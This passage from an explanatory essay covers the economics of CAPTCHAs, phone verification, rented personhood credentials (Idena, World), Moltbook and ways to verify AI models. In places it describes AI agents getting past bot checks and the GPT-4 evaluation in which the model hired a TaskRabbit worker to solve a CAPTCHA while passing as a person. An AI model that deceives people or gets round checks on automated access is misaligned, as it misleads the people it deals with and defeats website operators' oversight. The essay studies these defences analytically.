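An established account did not get the agents past every system. The invisible version of reCAPTCHA v2, which shows a puzzle only to visitors it flags as suspicious, admitted two of the four agents with the established account and refused the other two. The paper's discussion says at one point that invisible reCAPTCHA v2 admitted all four, but its results table contradicts this. Turnstile's verdicts varied with the browser and how each agent controlled it, not with the account. But in the researchers' crawl of 350,174 home pages, reCAPTCHA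 v3 made up 67% of the installations of these four systems, so its dependence on history affects many websites.

Ousat and colleagues conclude that, once an attacker has a trusted account, the defence adds no measurable cost to each further attempt. This is the main difference between an answer and a history. An answer works once, so an attacker who wants a thousand passes has to buy at least a thousand answers. If an account costs F and works n times before the defence stops trusting it, its cost per pass is

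F / n.

The researchers already had the account they used, so their experiment doesn't measure F. It also provides little evidence about n, because the 800 attempts with different models took place on quiet test pages, and Google might react differently to 800 registrations at a busy website.

Whether an established account is cheaper than a solver service depends on the account's price and how many times it works. Suppose an account cost $10. It would have to work about 2,100 times before it became cheaper per pass than the best solver service at its highest price. If the defence stopped trusting the account after 100 uses, each pass would cost 10 cents, about 21 times the solver service's price.

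Solver services already seem to sell history along with answers. Nguyen and colleagues found that some services encouraged workers to "enrich" their accounts' histories to get better scores. Ousat and colleagues suspect that the one service with a majority of passes used real browsers with real profiles.

Ousat and colleagues mainly recommend making trust harder to transfer, for example by tying it to a particular device. Mozilla objects to device checks, and they would also do little against a person who runs an agent on the trusted device. Ousat and colleagues therefore also suggest checks that distinguish having an account from automating its use, but that brings back the problem of telling a person from a program.

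### Programs that sell answers and programs that buy them

Programs usually buy answers from people through a solver service. *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* (Teoh, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the reverse, a program working for such a service. The program, Halligan, uses a general vision-language model to solve puzzles it hasn't been trained on. It solved 60.7% of 2,600 test puzzles of 26 types. The researchers then signed it up at a solver service meant for human workers, where it solved 70.6% of the puzzles it received over 30 days.

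The solver service's customers paid for human labour but got a program's answers. The project page for *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?* reproduces the data sent with one task, which include the worker's reputation and accuracy. The service tracked whether answers were correct, and a program could pass that check as well as a person could. Customers had little reason to object, since a correct answer is equally useful to them whether a person or a program produced it.

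At the reported prices, though, people were still cheaper than Halligan or general models. The task on the project page paid $0.001, while *Robot Visions* (2026) puts Halligan's cost at $0.024 per puzzle. At a success rate of 70.6%, each correct answer cost about 3.4 cents, or 34 times what the worker earned. *COGNITION* (2025) put the cost of a success at under 10 cents for the puzzles that general models handled well, and at ten to a hundred times more for six harder types.

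Specialised software, such as Salman and Bicakci's solver, has probably changed this for common puzzles. In *Broken Gates*, some services returned codes within about ten seconds, which Ousat and colleagues take as a sign of automation. Others took 40 seconds or more. Customers use the same interface either way, so a service can switch from people to software whenever software is cheaper, and the price of an answer will follow the cheaper of the two.

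Programs have also begun to hire people directly. In the best-known case, GPT-4 used a TaskRabbit worker. According to the Alignment Research Center's record, it was supposed to use a CAPTCHA-solving service, but opening an account there required solving a CAPTCHA. Solver services also screen visitors for their own reasons. In 2010, one kept out Westerners by asking for the name of the Russian prime minister in Cyrillic.

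*How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* points out that the evaluators gave the program both the task and a debit card with $250 on it, so the run is poor evidence that a program would seek human help on its own. The run does show how much one hired person can help. With a working account, $250 would have bought about 83,000 to 250,000 answers at $1 to $3 per thousand.

Unlike GPT-4 on TaskRabbit, AI agents on RentAHuman don't need to pretend to be people. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED figures showing that more than 518,000 people had signed up by mid-February 2026 and just over 11,000 tasks had been posted, or about 47 people per task. An Ars Technica reporter earned nothing in two days on the site (*I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026). The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator has since described live uses, such as a laundromat managed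 by AI.

Motoyama and colleagues saw the same imbalance in 2010, when far more people were looking for CAPTCHA work than were offering it. A surplus of workers tends to keep wages low. Mehta and Deshkumar compare RentAHuman to a solver service that can also act in the physical world. They found six kinds of abuse there, including credential fraud and impersonation. A check that requires someone to turn up in person still costs much more to pass than a puzzle, because the attacker has to pay for a trip instead of a few seconds' work, but the attacker no longer needs to know anyone in the right city.

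### What a phone number costs

Many websites add a phone check to the puzzle by texting a code to the number a new user gives. In 2010 this seemed to work well. Motoyama and colleagues reported that Gmail accounts, which had typically sold for $8 per thousand, became hard to find at any price after Google began asking suspicious-looking new users for a phone number. The researchers expected criminals to respond by using infected smartphones.

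What grew up instead was a trade in phone numbers. Sellers keep thousands of SIM cards, receive the texts and pass on the codes. In a study published in Science in December 2025, researchers at Cambridge tracked a year of prices for more than 500 online platforms. University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives the average price of one verification:

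| Country of the number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo ID. Prices also varied by platform, from about 8 cents for Meta to $1.02 for WhatsApp.

These are list prices, and not every verification works. The Cambridge price index weights each average by the number of verifications sellers have in stock, according to COTSI's *Methodology*, so a seller with a large stock of poor numbers can pull the average down. When the researchers tried to verify US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% with another. If both had charged the US average and kept the money for failures, a working account would have cost about $1.24 from the first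 and 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from whether the numbers were virtual or on physical SIM cards. Platforms have learned to block many virtual numbers, which businesses can buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, told The Jerusalem Post that "the costs are absolutely trivial". That is true for an influence campaign. The Cambridge page mentions a network of 1,140 AI-run accounts on X, and verifying them all at the platform's average price would cost $114. But for the spammer in the earlier example, paying 26 cents per account would raise the break-even point from 100 messages to 26,000.

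The phone check also greatly raises the cost of attacks that need millions of identities. If each of the nearly 18 million bot comments on net neutrality had required a CAPTCHA, the answers would have cost about $36,000 at $2 per thousand. If each comment had also needed its own US phone number, the total would have been about $4.7 million at average prices, and such a large order would probably have driven prices up.

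A high price for phone numbers in one country protects a website only if buyers can't use cheaper ones from another country. University of Cambridge researchers found that prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Both apps can reveal the country of a user's number, so an account meant to influence local voters needs a local number. The researchers found no link between elections and prices for Facebook, where an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

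Laws can restrict supply, but sellers can move to other countries. After Russia banned registering accounts for third parties, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers, but those based in Russia kept selling foreign ones.

### Cheap for a user, expensive for a buyer

Ousat and colleagues argue that defences based on trust must use signals that ordinary people can get easily, or they will turn those people away, and that attackers can then get the same signals just as easily. The argument is right about passing a check once, since one established account or one phone number costs an attacker little more than it costs anyone else.

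That argument is less convincing for large attacks. Most people need only one phone number, which they already have, while someone running a thousand fake accounts may have to buy a thousand verifications. The attacker would then pay far more than an ordinary user, even if each number costs the same. A history loses this advantage when an attacker can use one account to pass the check on any number of visits.

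A defence could limit how often an account can vouch for someone. Few people register at more than five websites in a day. If the provider of a risk score stopped trusting an account after five registrations in a day, most users would never notice, but an attacker who wanted 10,000 registrations a day would need 2,000 established accounts. The provider would have to count each account's registrations across websites, which would reveal a lot about the account's owner unless the provider used something like the anonymous counters in personhood credentials.

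*Broken Gates* doesn't provide the numbers needed to tell whether this would work. Researchers could find them by buying established accounts on the open market, recording their prices, and counting how many passes each account gives at busy websites before its score falls. If a pass still cost a fraction of a cent, a human history would be worth about as much as a CAPTCHA answer, and websites could use it only to discourage the least profitable abuse. If a pass cost several dollars, detecting a human history would protect most free accounts, but not a bank account with savings in it.

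The same study would also need to measure how often the check rejects honest users. *Broken Gates* shows that agents without an established history failed reCAPTCHA v3 every time, but it didn't test people in the same browsers. Someone who has just bought a first computer, or who regularly clears their browsing data for privacy, may look much like those agents and may also be rejected.

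## Can a verified identity be rented?

One solver service can sell thousands of CAPTCHA answers, and one established account can pass a check repeatedly. A personhood credential should be harder to buy in bulk, because an issuer gives each person only one. But holders can rent theirs out, and if the rent is low, an attacker can pay to appear as a thousand visitors, each backed by a different real person.

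The best evidence on renting comes from Idena, a blockchain project that promised every verified person one account, one vote and an equal reward. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) follows the project from its launch in August 2019 to a crisis in May 2022. Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman hold its tokens, so they have an interest in its reputation. But the study describes a failure, and anyone can check its transaction data on the public blockchain.

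### Six puzzles in two minutes

Idena tested all participants at the same time. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles that other participants had made from photographs. Each puzzle showed the same pictures in two orders, and the participant had to pick the order that told a story. Sessions took place every one to three weeks, with longer gaps as the network grew. An account needed four successful sessions to reach full "human" status, and it lost its status if its holder kept missing or failing sessions.

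The shared start time enforced the limit per person, since someone solving puzzles for one account had little time to solve them for another. The authors estimate from anecdotes that a few quick people managed two accounts and, very rarely, three. They report that bots failed to create fake accounts throughout the period. Current models might do better, but what went wrong at Idena did not depend on machines solving the puzzles.

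Idena also made accounts hard to sell. It locked 20% of an account's earnings as a deposit, which the holder could withdraw only by giving up the account's verified status. A seller could keep a copy of the account's secret key and withdraw the deposit as soon as the buyer had paid. The buyer also needed someone to pass the next session.

### How operators gained control

Operators got around both obstacles by hiring people instead of buying accounts. An operator paid recruits in local currency to solve the puzzles at each session and kept the keys to their accounts. Some recruits used modified versions of Idena's software that hid the key from them, so they couldn't withdraw the deposit, and the rewards went to the operator. In December 2020 a Russian operator told the Idena team about a pool of more than 500 paid participants.

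Ohlhaver and colleagues call this puppeteering. "Strong" puppets don't know that their account has a key. "Semi-strong" puppets have the key but share it without understanding its importance. Idena's test still worked as designed, because real people solved the puzzles. But the test couldn't show that those people controlled the accounts between sessions.

Operators described their business as a service. Earning the full rewards required keeping a computer running, updating software and exchanging tokens for local money, and an operator could do this for hundreds of people. In March 2021 Idena tried to make these arrangements public by letting accounts join open pools. A pool's operator could run one computer for all its accounts without needing their keys, and Idena gave each pool a single vote.

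The change made large pools more profitable. Let a be the number of accounts, c and m what each earns from sessions and from helping to run the network, t the cost of a participant's time, and n the cost of running a computer. The operator's profit rose from

a(c + m − t − n)

to

a(c + m − t) − n.

An operator with 1,000 accounts now paid for one computer instead of 1,000. Between June 2021 and May 2022, pools of more than 15 accounts grew from 22% to 61% of the network, while accounts outside any pool fell from 62% to 27%.

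### Inferring who controlled the accounts

The authors examined all 31 pools that had ever had more than 100 accounts, looking for signs that one party held many keys. In every pool, accounts joined or closed at the same time or one right after another, which independent people would be unlikely to do. With minor exceptions, operators kept the rewards, and accounts sent them rewards they had earned before joining. When an account closed, its deposit went to the operator too. The authors then treated pools that sent each other money as having one owner, which reduced the 31 pools to 23 entities.

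| May 2022 | Accounts controlled | Rewards controlled |
|---|---|---|
| All 23 entities | about 40% | about 48% |
| The largest three | about 19% | about 24% |

This is strong evidence that operators held the keys, but weaker evidence that the identity holders were puppets, because some people might knowingly have left their keys with an operator they trusted. The paper argues that a custody business of that size would have produced advertisements, complaints or lawsuits, and it reports finding none, but the research did not include a systematic search of Idena's community channels.

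The operators' own statements are better evidence. Two operators, from Russia and Indonesia, together controlled about 14% of all accounts and said they paid participants. An Egyptian operator posted a video of children taking part, but it was unclear whether the children were paid or thought they were playing a game. The 40% figure may also be too low, because 84 smaller pools that held another 21.5% of accounts were not examined.

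Whether the holders understood the bargain matters little for a per-person limit, because one party directed hundreds of accounts either way. Ohlhaver and colleagues therefore note that Idena filtered out bots but not people who act like bots, and they call filtering out such people a social problem rather than a technical one. A paid worker and a willing member of a cooperative can produce identical transactions, so a rule that excluded one would probably exclude the other.

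Idena limited the damage to its voting by giving each pool only one vote. As a result, accounts outside pools held about 89% of the votes in May 2022, and they used those votes to change the system. The limit worked because operators had declared their pools to save money on computers. If votes had been worth more than the savings, operators could have kept their accounts separate.

### What a thousand identities would cost

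An Idena account earned roughly $2 to $14 per session for about 30 minutes of work. The study doesn't record how much of that the participants received, so it compares the rewards with median hourly wages, which it puts at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia. Those figures give two estimates for a thousand identities:

| | One session | Four sessions, for full status |
|---|---|---|
| Renter matches the whole reward | $2,000 to $14,000 | $8,000 to $56,000 |
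| Renter pays the median local wage | $360 to $1,090 | $1,440 to $4,360 |

Both estimates assume that everyone turns up and passes, that recruiting and supervising people costs nothing, and that the thousandth person charges no more than the first. The reward also varied with the price of Idena's token. It once reached $98, and matching that for 1,000 people would cost $98,000 per session.

An operator inside Idena did even better than the table suggests. At the lowest reward, a thousand accounts brought in $2,000 per session, more than the wage bill in either country, so Idena was in effect paying operators to collect identities. An operator could also have rented out the accounts while still receiving the rewards, and so might have charged very little for them. A credential that pays its holders nothing would remove this subsidy.

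At the Indonesian wage, an identity for one session costs 36 cents, only 10 cents more than sellers charge on average to verify an account with a US phone number. Matching a $14 reward would cost more than 50 times as much as the phone verification. The strength of a per-person limit therefore depends heavily on which estimate is closer to the market price.

Even a high price might not protect a credential that many websites accept. *The economic security of Proof of Personhood services*, an undated post, compares C(n), the cost of n extra identities, with V(n), their value to an attacker. Attackers keep buying as long as another identity is worth more than it costs. Hiring people costs about the same for each identity, so C(n) grows only with n. But V(n) also grows with every new website that accepts the credential, because an attacker can use the same identities there. The post's rough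 guess is that an extra identity costs about $20 a month on Idena and about $30 on Proof of Humanity, which registers people by video.

### Sales of World IDs

World, then called Worldcoin, had a black market before its official launch. In May 2023 the Chinese outlet BlockBeats reported that people in China, where the project didn't operate, were buying iris scans from residents of Cambodia, Kenya and other countries. CryptoSlate's *Worldcoin faces privacy concerns as iris scan black market emerges* gives prices as low as $30. According to Biometric Update's *Worldcoin may have a biometric data black market problem*, BlockBeats didn't establish whether the scans were genuine or whether anyone had successfully registered with them.

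The company denied that there was a trade in scans but said it had detected several hundred cases of fraud. It told Gizmodo that it was mainly concerned about the sale of verified World IDs. The Block's *Sam Altman’s Worldcoin rolls out fresh measures to combat black market* (2023) reports that the company acknowledged the problem and outlined plans to contain it. The Conversation's *Worldcoin is scanning eyeballs to build a global ID and finance system* repeats allegations that speculators persuaded people in Cambodia and Kenya to enrol and then sell their IDs and tokens.

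The $30 is poor evidence of what a personhood credential would rent for. It was an asking price for a one-off sale, and the buyers reportedly wanted the free coins that came with an account. A spammer who didn't want the coins might have paid less.

Many people will enrol with World for money. Global Voices' *‘I sold my iris; now what?’* (2025) reports that people in São Paulo could get about 600 reais ($105) in World's cryptocurrency for a scan. By the company's count, at least 400,000 residents enrolled between November 2024 and February 2025. World paid for enrolment, not for the use of anyone's identity, but people who enrol only for the money may later rent out their credentials cheaply.

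Adler and colleagues foresee "authentication farms", in which many credential holders authenticate for whoever pays. Idena's pools are the closest documented example, whereas the reports about World describe one-off sales. RentAHuman also offers a general market for such work, and Porcelli reports that tasks there pay a median of $25.

Ohlhaver and colleagues describe a plan by World that would make a one-off sale of a World ID less attractive. Holders could return to an Orb for a new ID, which would cancel the old one, so a buyer could lose the ID at any time. As far as Ohlhaver and colleagues knew, World hadn't introduced this by December 2023.

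World also proposed to check the holder's face on their phone. Its white paper conceded that nobody can be certain that the phone is running the right code or that its camera input is genuine. A similar face check now protects Zoom calls, but Torpey reports that one check lasts 24 hours by default. A buyer would need the seller's help every day, and so would have to hire the seller instead of paying once. The same change happened at Idena, where puppeteering took over after the project discouraged sales. The authors warn that a trade in accounts may be a sign of weak protection and an early stage of puppeteering.

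### Making it costly or risky to lend

Repeated tests turn the price of an account into a wage. If a test takes h hours, the holder accepts w dollars an hour, and there are f tests a month, the rent is at least

f × h × w.

At the Indonesian median wage, half an hour of testing every three weeks costs about 50 cents a month. Testing ten times as often would raise the cost to about $5, but honest users would also have to take ten times as many tests.

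Deposits work if the person being paid can take the money and then betray the operator. The post on economic security proposes that anyone whose face appears in a registration should be able to reclaim the account later, along with the operator's deposit. If a fraction r of people do so, each account the operator keeps costs an extra

r / (1 − r)

deposits on average. With a $150 deposit, that adds about $17 if one person in ten reclaims and $150 if half do. The operator also loses the wages paid to the people who reclaimed.

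This only works if people know about the option and can use it. At Idena, the participants who most needed protection had never held a key. In December 2020 Idena began printing its web address across the puzzles to alert them, but the pools kept growing. Few participants came to understand their position. In one case where someone apparently did, an operator complained of a theft after a person in the pool had seemingly obtained the keys and taken everyone's rewards.

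A third approach puts the lender's own secrets at risk, and Porcelli describes two such designs. One reveals a token's owner after more than N uses in the same context, so it doesn't affect a renter who stays within N. The other lets a buyer steal the seller's secret if the seller helps with a purchase. That would deter people whose secret protects something valuable, but not someone with an empty account. Neither design works yet with Porcelli's tokens for EU wallets.

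Websites can also punish lenders. Adler and colleagues suggest suspending people who fail to deal with harm caused by their AI agents, but someone who enrolled only for the money would lose nothing except future rent. The website would also have to connect the abuse to the lender, which Porcelli's unlinkable tokens are meant to prevent.

### Why knowing a key doesn't prove sole control

Deposits and exposed secrets both rely on distrust between lender and renter to discourage renting. A renter with a copy of the key can rob the lender, and a lender who keeps a copy can interfere with the renter. Key encumbrance removes both risks by giving the key to a program that neither can override.

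Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2024), in *Liquefaction*, built a cryptocurrency wallet that does this. It generates the key inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor whose contents outsiders can't read or alter. Nobody sees the key. Anyone who wants a signature has to ask the wallet, which applies a rule

Γ(P, m, st) → 0 or 1.

Here P is the person asking, m the message they want signed, and st the current state, such as the date. The wallet signs only if the result is 1. A lender could set a rule that lets a renter sign votes for a week, blocks the lender from voting during that week, and lets nobody spend the lender's money. The renter can rely on getting the votes, and the lender's savings are safe.

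The wallet leaves no direct trace on the blockchain of who is using an account. Austgen and colleagues used it to demonstrate a secret market for votes. They also explain how it undermines "soulbound" tokens, digital identity documents meant to stay with one person forever. The owner can rent out the account while the token stays in it.

Their proposed countermeasure is a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that someone has direct access to a key and can use it for any purpose. An ordinary signature shows only that they could get one message signed. For example, Alice might sell her vote by locking her key in a wallet that signs only votes for Bob. If the election required a proof of complete knowledge, she would have to show that she could still vote for anyone, so she couldn't guarantee her vote to a buyer.

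However, a key is a number that more than one person can know. A proof of complete knowledge shows that at least one party has unrestricted use of the key, but not that this party is the person who enrolled or that nobody else has a copy. No calculation with the key can show either, because everyone who has the key can do the same calculation. As Ohlhaver and colleagues point out, Idena's operators had complete knowledge of their puppets' keys, so they could have passed this check too.

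The post on economic security suggests an in-person version, in which a community notary watches a phone sign a random challenge in flight mode or inside a foil container. The foil prevents a relay during the test, like the metal box that Bengio and colleagues proposed for identity cards, so the key must be on the phone. An operator could still have a copy of the key at home.

A verified identity can be rented even if only its holder controls the key. The holder can still follow a paying customer's instructions, and the signatures would look the same as if the holder had made the choices.

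### Credentials that a buyer cannot trust

Simultaneous in-person events, where each person in the room gets one token, make it more expensive to hire people. An operator would have to pay for travel and several hours of each person's time instead of two minutes of solving puzzles. But attendees could still hand over their tokens outside, so the event limits the number of tokens but doesn't show who will use them.

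Merino and Ford (2025), in *Coercion-Resistant E-voting and Proof of Personhood*, therefore add a step that makes purchased credentials unreliable. They developed it for online voting, where buyers and bullies can watch people vote at home:

1. Each attendee receives a single-use ticket and enters a private booth.
2. A machine in the booth prints one real credential and as many fake ones as the person wants. The order of printing shows which is real, but the person can't prove that order to anyone later.
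3. The person shows any one of the credentials on the way out and keeps them all.
4. Votes cast with real and fake credentials both appear to go through. The system later shuffles the votes to hide who cast them, discards the fake ones and counts the rest.

A person under pressure can hand over a fake and vote freely in private. If a fraction f of the credentials on sale are fake and each costs p, a buyer pays

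p / (1 − f)

for each vote that counts. At $10 each, with three-quarters of them fake, a real vote costs $40. Sellers can also print several fakes and sell them to different buyers, which would push the price up further.

In a user study that Merino and Ford report, 96% of participants understood what fake credentials were for and 76% created at least one, but only 53% said they would create one in real life. Fake credentials let people cheat the buyer, but someone who doesn't care about the election may sell the real one. The researchers say it is an open problem whether people can and will lie to a coercer.

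The method also needs an outcome that the buyer cannot observe. A vote is suitable because the buyer sees only the total. If a website opens an account for real credentials and refuses fake ones, the buyer can tell them apart by trying to log in. Rewards like Idena's would also reveal a fake, because it would earn nothing. Fake credentials could therefore protect polls and public consultations much better than email accounts or welfare payments.

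### Measuring the rent

The Idena study shows that people will rent out verified identities on a large scale when the system pays them to hold one. It doesn't show what they would charge to lend a credential that earns nothing, or one they need in daily life. Researchers could find out by renting credentials of a kind already in wide use, with the issuer's permission and without using them to deceive anyone. They would need to record the price per month, how many of the identities worked, how many still worked after the next face check or session, and how much the price rose between the tenth identity and the ten-thousandth.

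Such an audit matters more for personhood credentials than it did for Idena. Ohlhaver and her co-authors could detect common control because every transfer was public. Unlinkable pseudonyms hide it, so a farm with a thousand credential holders could use their credentials on a hundred websites without anyone seeing that the same thousand people were behind all the accounts. The market price may be the only outside evidence of how common renting is.

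If someone could rent a thousand working identities for a few hundred dollars a month, a limit per person would protect a website little better than requiring a phone number does. If identities cost $20 each and became scarce after a few thousand, the limit would stop most spam and make it very hard to flood a public consultation with 18 million comments.

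## Do checks for the presence of an AI fail in the same way?

A website that wants human visitors can get rented people whose accounts a program runs. Conversely, a few services want to hear from an AI, or from one particular model, but a person may be behind what they receive.

The best-documented case is Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only, which opened in late January 2026. Humans were "welcome to observe", according to its front page. Within days, agents had apparently discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026), in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, count about 185,000 active agents and more than 4 million posts.

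### What Moltbook checked

Agents typically reached Moltbook through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) reports that the software registered with a single request, and a human then confirmed the account by email and with a post on X. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a human as optional. Either way, the account posted with a secret key. The key was evidence of which account had posted, but not that a model had written the text, since the owner could post with the same key.

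The security company Wiz examined Moltbook's database at the end of January, and its *Hacking Moltbook* reports 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. Moltbook had no way to tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. According to The Daily Wire's *Did AI Social Network Moltbook Need Humans After All?*, a Wiz researcher had registered about 500,000 of the accounts himself. Without them, the average falls to about 59. Since one person could register half a million agents, the number of registrations was poor evidence of how many AIs were taking part.

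In early February Moltbook added a challenge. According to skills.cat's *moltbook bot*, a copy of Moltbook's instructions, a post may stay hidden until the agent solves a maths problem, although trusted agents and administrators are exempt. An example in ClawHub's *Moltbook Publisher* asks for the new speed of a lobster that slows down, in text full of stray capitals and symbols. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that a person can solve the problem by hand or with a language model. The challenge may discourage crude floods like the one on 31 January, when a single operator probably sent 4,999 posts in one minute, but it doesn't test who wrote a post, because the problem is unrelated to the post.

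Meta agreed to buy Moltbook in March. Tech Newsday's *Meta acquires AI agent network Moltbook* quotes an internal message in which a Meta executive praised Moltbook's registry of agents "verified and tethered to human owners". Such a registry could help show who is responsible for an agent, but a reader still couldn't tell whether the agent or its owner had written a post.

### How much of the talk was the agents' own?

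People can also steer an agent without writing its posts. An agent's owner writes configuration files that set its beliefs, personality and posting rules, and can tell it what to post about. Moltbook also steered the agents, using a checklist that they regularly fetched from its server and followed. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes using 41 archived copies of Moltbook's instructions. New hard limits changed the agents' behaviour immediately, but advice, such as upvoting good posts, had no effect until it became a step in the checklist.

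Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate human influence from the agents' own behaviour by looking at when they posted. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas a person prompts it at odd times. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation,

CoV = σ / μ,

where μ is the average interval between an account's posts and σ is the standard deviation of those intervals. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of 0.18. Intervals of half an hour, 1 hour, 12 hours and 2.5 hours have the same average but a CoV of 1.17.

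Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

The measure can misclassify an autonomous agent as a steered one. If an agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p, its CoV is √(1 − p) on average. An agent that posts half the time therefore scores about 0.71, which puts it in the middle group without any human prompting. A single long interruption can raise the score further. An agent with nineteen intervals of exactly 4 hours and one of 44 hours scores 1.45, which would count as human-influenced. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, so the outage could have pushed some regular agents over the threshold if the calculation included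 the gap. The autonomous share also depended on the period, ranging from 9.2% to 47.9% in windows of a few days.

Li did not know the true status of any account, and relied mainly on the outage to validate the method. Moltbook had cancelled every agent's credentials, so owners had to reconnect them. Li reports that irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours, and takes this to confirm that people were operating them. But elsewhere Li explains a rise in regular accounts after the restart by saying that they needed no manual reconfiguration and returned before the human operators. The two explanations cannot both be right. Even if irregular accounts did return first, that shows only that their owners were paying attention, which is weak evidence that the owners chose the words.

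The 54.8% is therefore a rough estimate. There is better evidence that people were behind some of the most famous material. Li cites Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on Moltbook. Li also looked for the first post on each of six popular themes and found that none came from a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" came from Moltbook's own instructions, which suggested that agents "share something you helped your human with today".

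Whether human influence matters depends on what the reader wants to know. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) studied Moltbook on the assumption that "there are no human users in the interaction loop". If that assumption is wrong, the paper's results describe a mixture of people and agents, and may not show how AI agents behave when left alone. But 10a Labs found 3,378 posts with explicitly malicious content, such as attempts to steal passwords, and notes that these are dangerous whether an agent or a person wrote them.

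### Reverse CAPTCHAs

A reverse CAPTCHA is a task that a model can do easily but an unaided person cannot finish in the time allowed. Early versions asked for calculations such as listing prime numbers. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *aCAPTCHA*, point out that a ten-line script can do these without any AI. Their own test requires reading. In each of three rounds, the visitor receives a dense technical report, such as a set of laboratory results, and has 15 seconds to answer a question about it. Later reports refer to earlier ones, so the visitor also has to remember what they read.

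The researchers estimated the least time a person would need from published reading and typing speeds. An average report was 682 tokens long. At 5 tokens a second for reading, 0.35 seconds for a decision and 0.9 tokens a second for typing a 10-token answer, one round takes

682 / 5 + 0.35 + 10 / 0.9 ≈ 148 seconds.

Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, took a median of 7.1 seconds. The human time comes from a model of reading, since no people were tested, and someone who skimmed for the answer might be quicker. Still, the estimate would have to be ten times too high for a person to meet the limit. Despite the agent's speed, its 20 sessions produced only 47 of a possible 60 rounds because some ended early on wrong answers, so at least seven sessions did not reach the end.

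A person with a model can pass by letting the model do all three rounds and then taking over. Xu and colleagues discuss a human with an AI assistant and argue that any human step would take too long, while a model that handles everything by itself is an agent by definition. That is correct about the test, but a service that admits the visitor has learned only that an agent was available for about 45 seconds, not who will write the messages that follow. The researchers concede that they cannot exclude a human whose tools meet the time limit.

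Repeating a check for an AI helps less than repeating a check for a human. The Human Challenge Oracle works by using up people's time, but a model doesn't get tired, and one person can run many copies of it. Repeating a reverse CAPTCHA would therefore add some computing costs but take almost none of the person's time.

### What a provider can prove about its model

Other checks aim to show that a particular model produced an output. Customers who pay for a model over the internet usually cannot see what is running. *NanoZK* (2026) lists ways a provider could cheat, such as substituting a cheaper model, secretly reducing the model's numerical precision, or returning stored answers.

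The simplest evidence is a response signed with the provider's own key, so that nobody can alter the text unnoticed. But a provider that secretly runs a cheaper model can sign that model's answers too.

Attested hardware requires less trust in the provider. A protected part of the processor, like the one that holds the keys in Liquefaction, computes a hash of the software and the model's weights (the numbers set by training). It signs this hash together with the output, using a key tied to the chip. A customer who knows the correct hash can check that the advertised model ran, as long as the manufacturer is honest and nobody has extracted the chip's key.

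Customers can also run a statistical test without the provider's help. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses a two-sample test. The tester sends the same prompts to the official model and the service, then checks whether both sets of answers could come from the same distribution. Suppose each is asked 1,000 times for a number from 1 to 10, and the official model picks 7 in 60% of cases but the service in only 45%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so a 15-point gap is strong evidence that the service is running a different model or different settings.

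*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied this test to three "shadow APIs", third-party services that sell access to well-known models. At one, the models sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini gave answers that differed detectably from the official ones on two sets of questions. According to the paper, passing would not certify a service, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. A service might also run the right model during the test and a cheaper one afterwards.

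A cryptographic proof of inference avoids relying on samples. Let x be the input, y the output, f the model's published design and W its secret weights. The provider proves that it knows some W for which

y = f(x, W),

without revealing W. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) points out that this shows only that some such weights exist, and they need not be those of a capable model. The provider would also have to commit to its weights in advance, and someone would have to establish that they belong to the advertised model.

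These proofs have been far too slow for everyday use. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that took 803 seconds per step for a model with 13 billion parameters. Each step produces one token, so a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days to prove. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a method that extends to a model with 671 billion parameters and keeps the time needed to check a proof constant. However, *NanoZK* measured proofs only for components smaller than those of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

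### Who chose the question, and who picked the answer?

A customer who buys access to a model writes the prompt and sees every answer, so it is enough to know which model ran. Someone reading a post on Moltbook sees one output and may know nothing about how it came about. The four methods leave that reader with different gaps:

| Method | Who chose the input? | Who selected the output? |
|---|---|---|
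| Signed response | Unknown, though the signature can cover the prompt | Unknown |
| Attested hardware | Unknown, though the chip can record the prompt | Unknown unless the chip also records every run |
| Statistical test | The tester chose the test prompts, but other users' prompts remain unknown | Unknown, since the test concerns the service and not a particular post |
| Proof of inference | Unknown, though the proof can disclose the prompt | Unknown |

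Evidence that a model produced a text can be almost worthless, depending on the input. If a person asks a model to repeat a paragraph word for word, the result is a genuine output of that model, even though the person wrote every word. Publishing the prompt would reveal this, but it would also reveal any private information in the prompt, and it wouldn't show who wrote the prompt.

Selection is harder to notice because the person need not write anything. If a model gives a startling answer with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n attempts is

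1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

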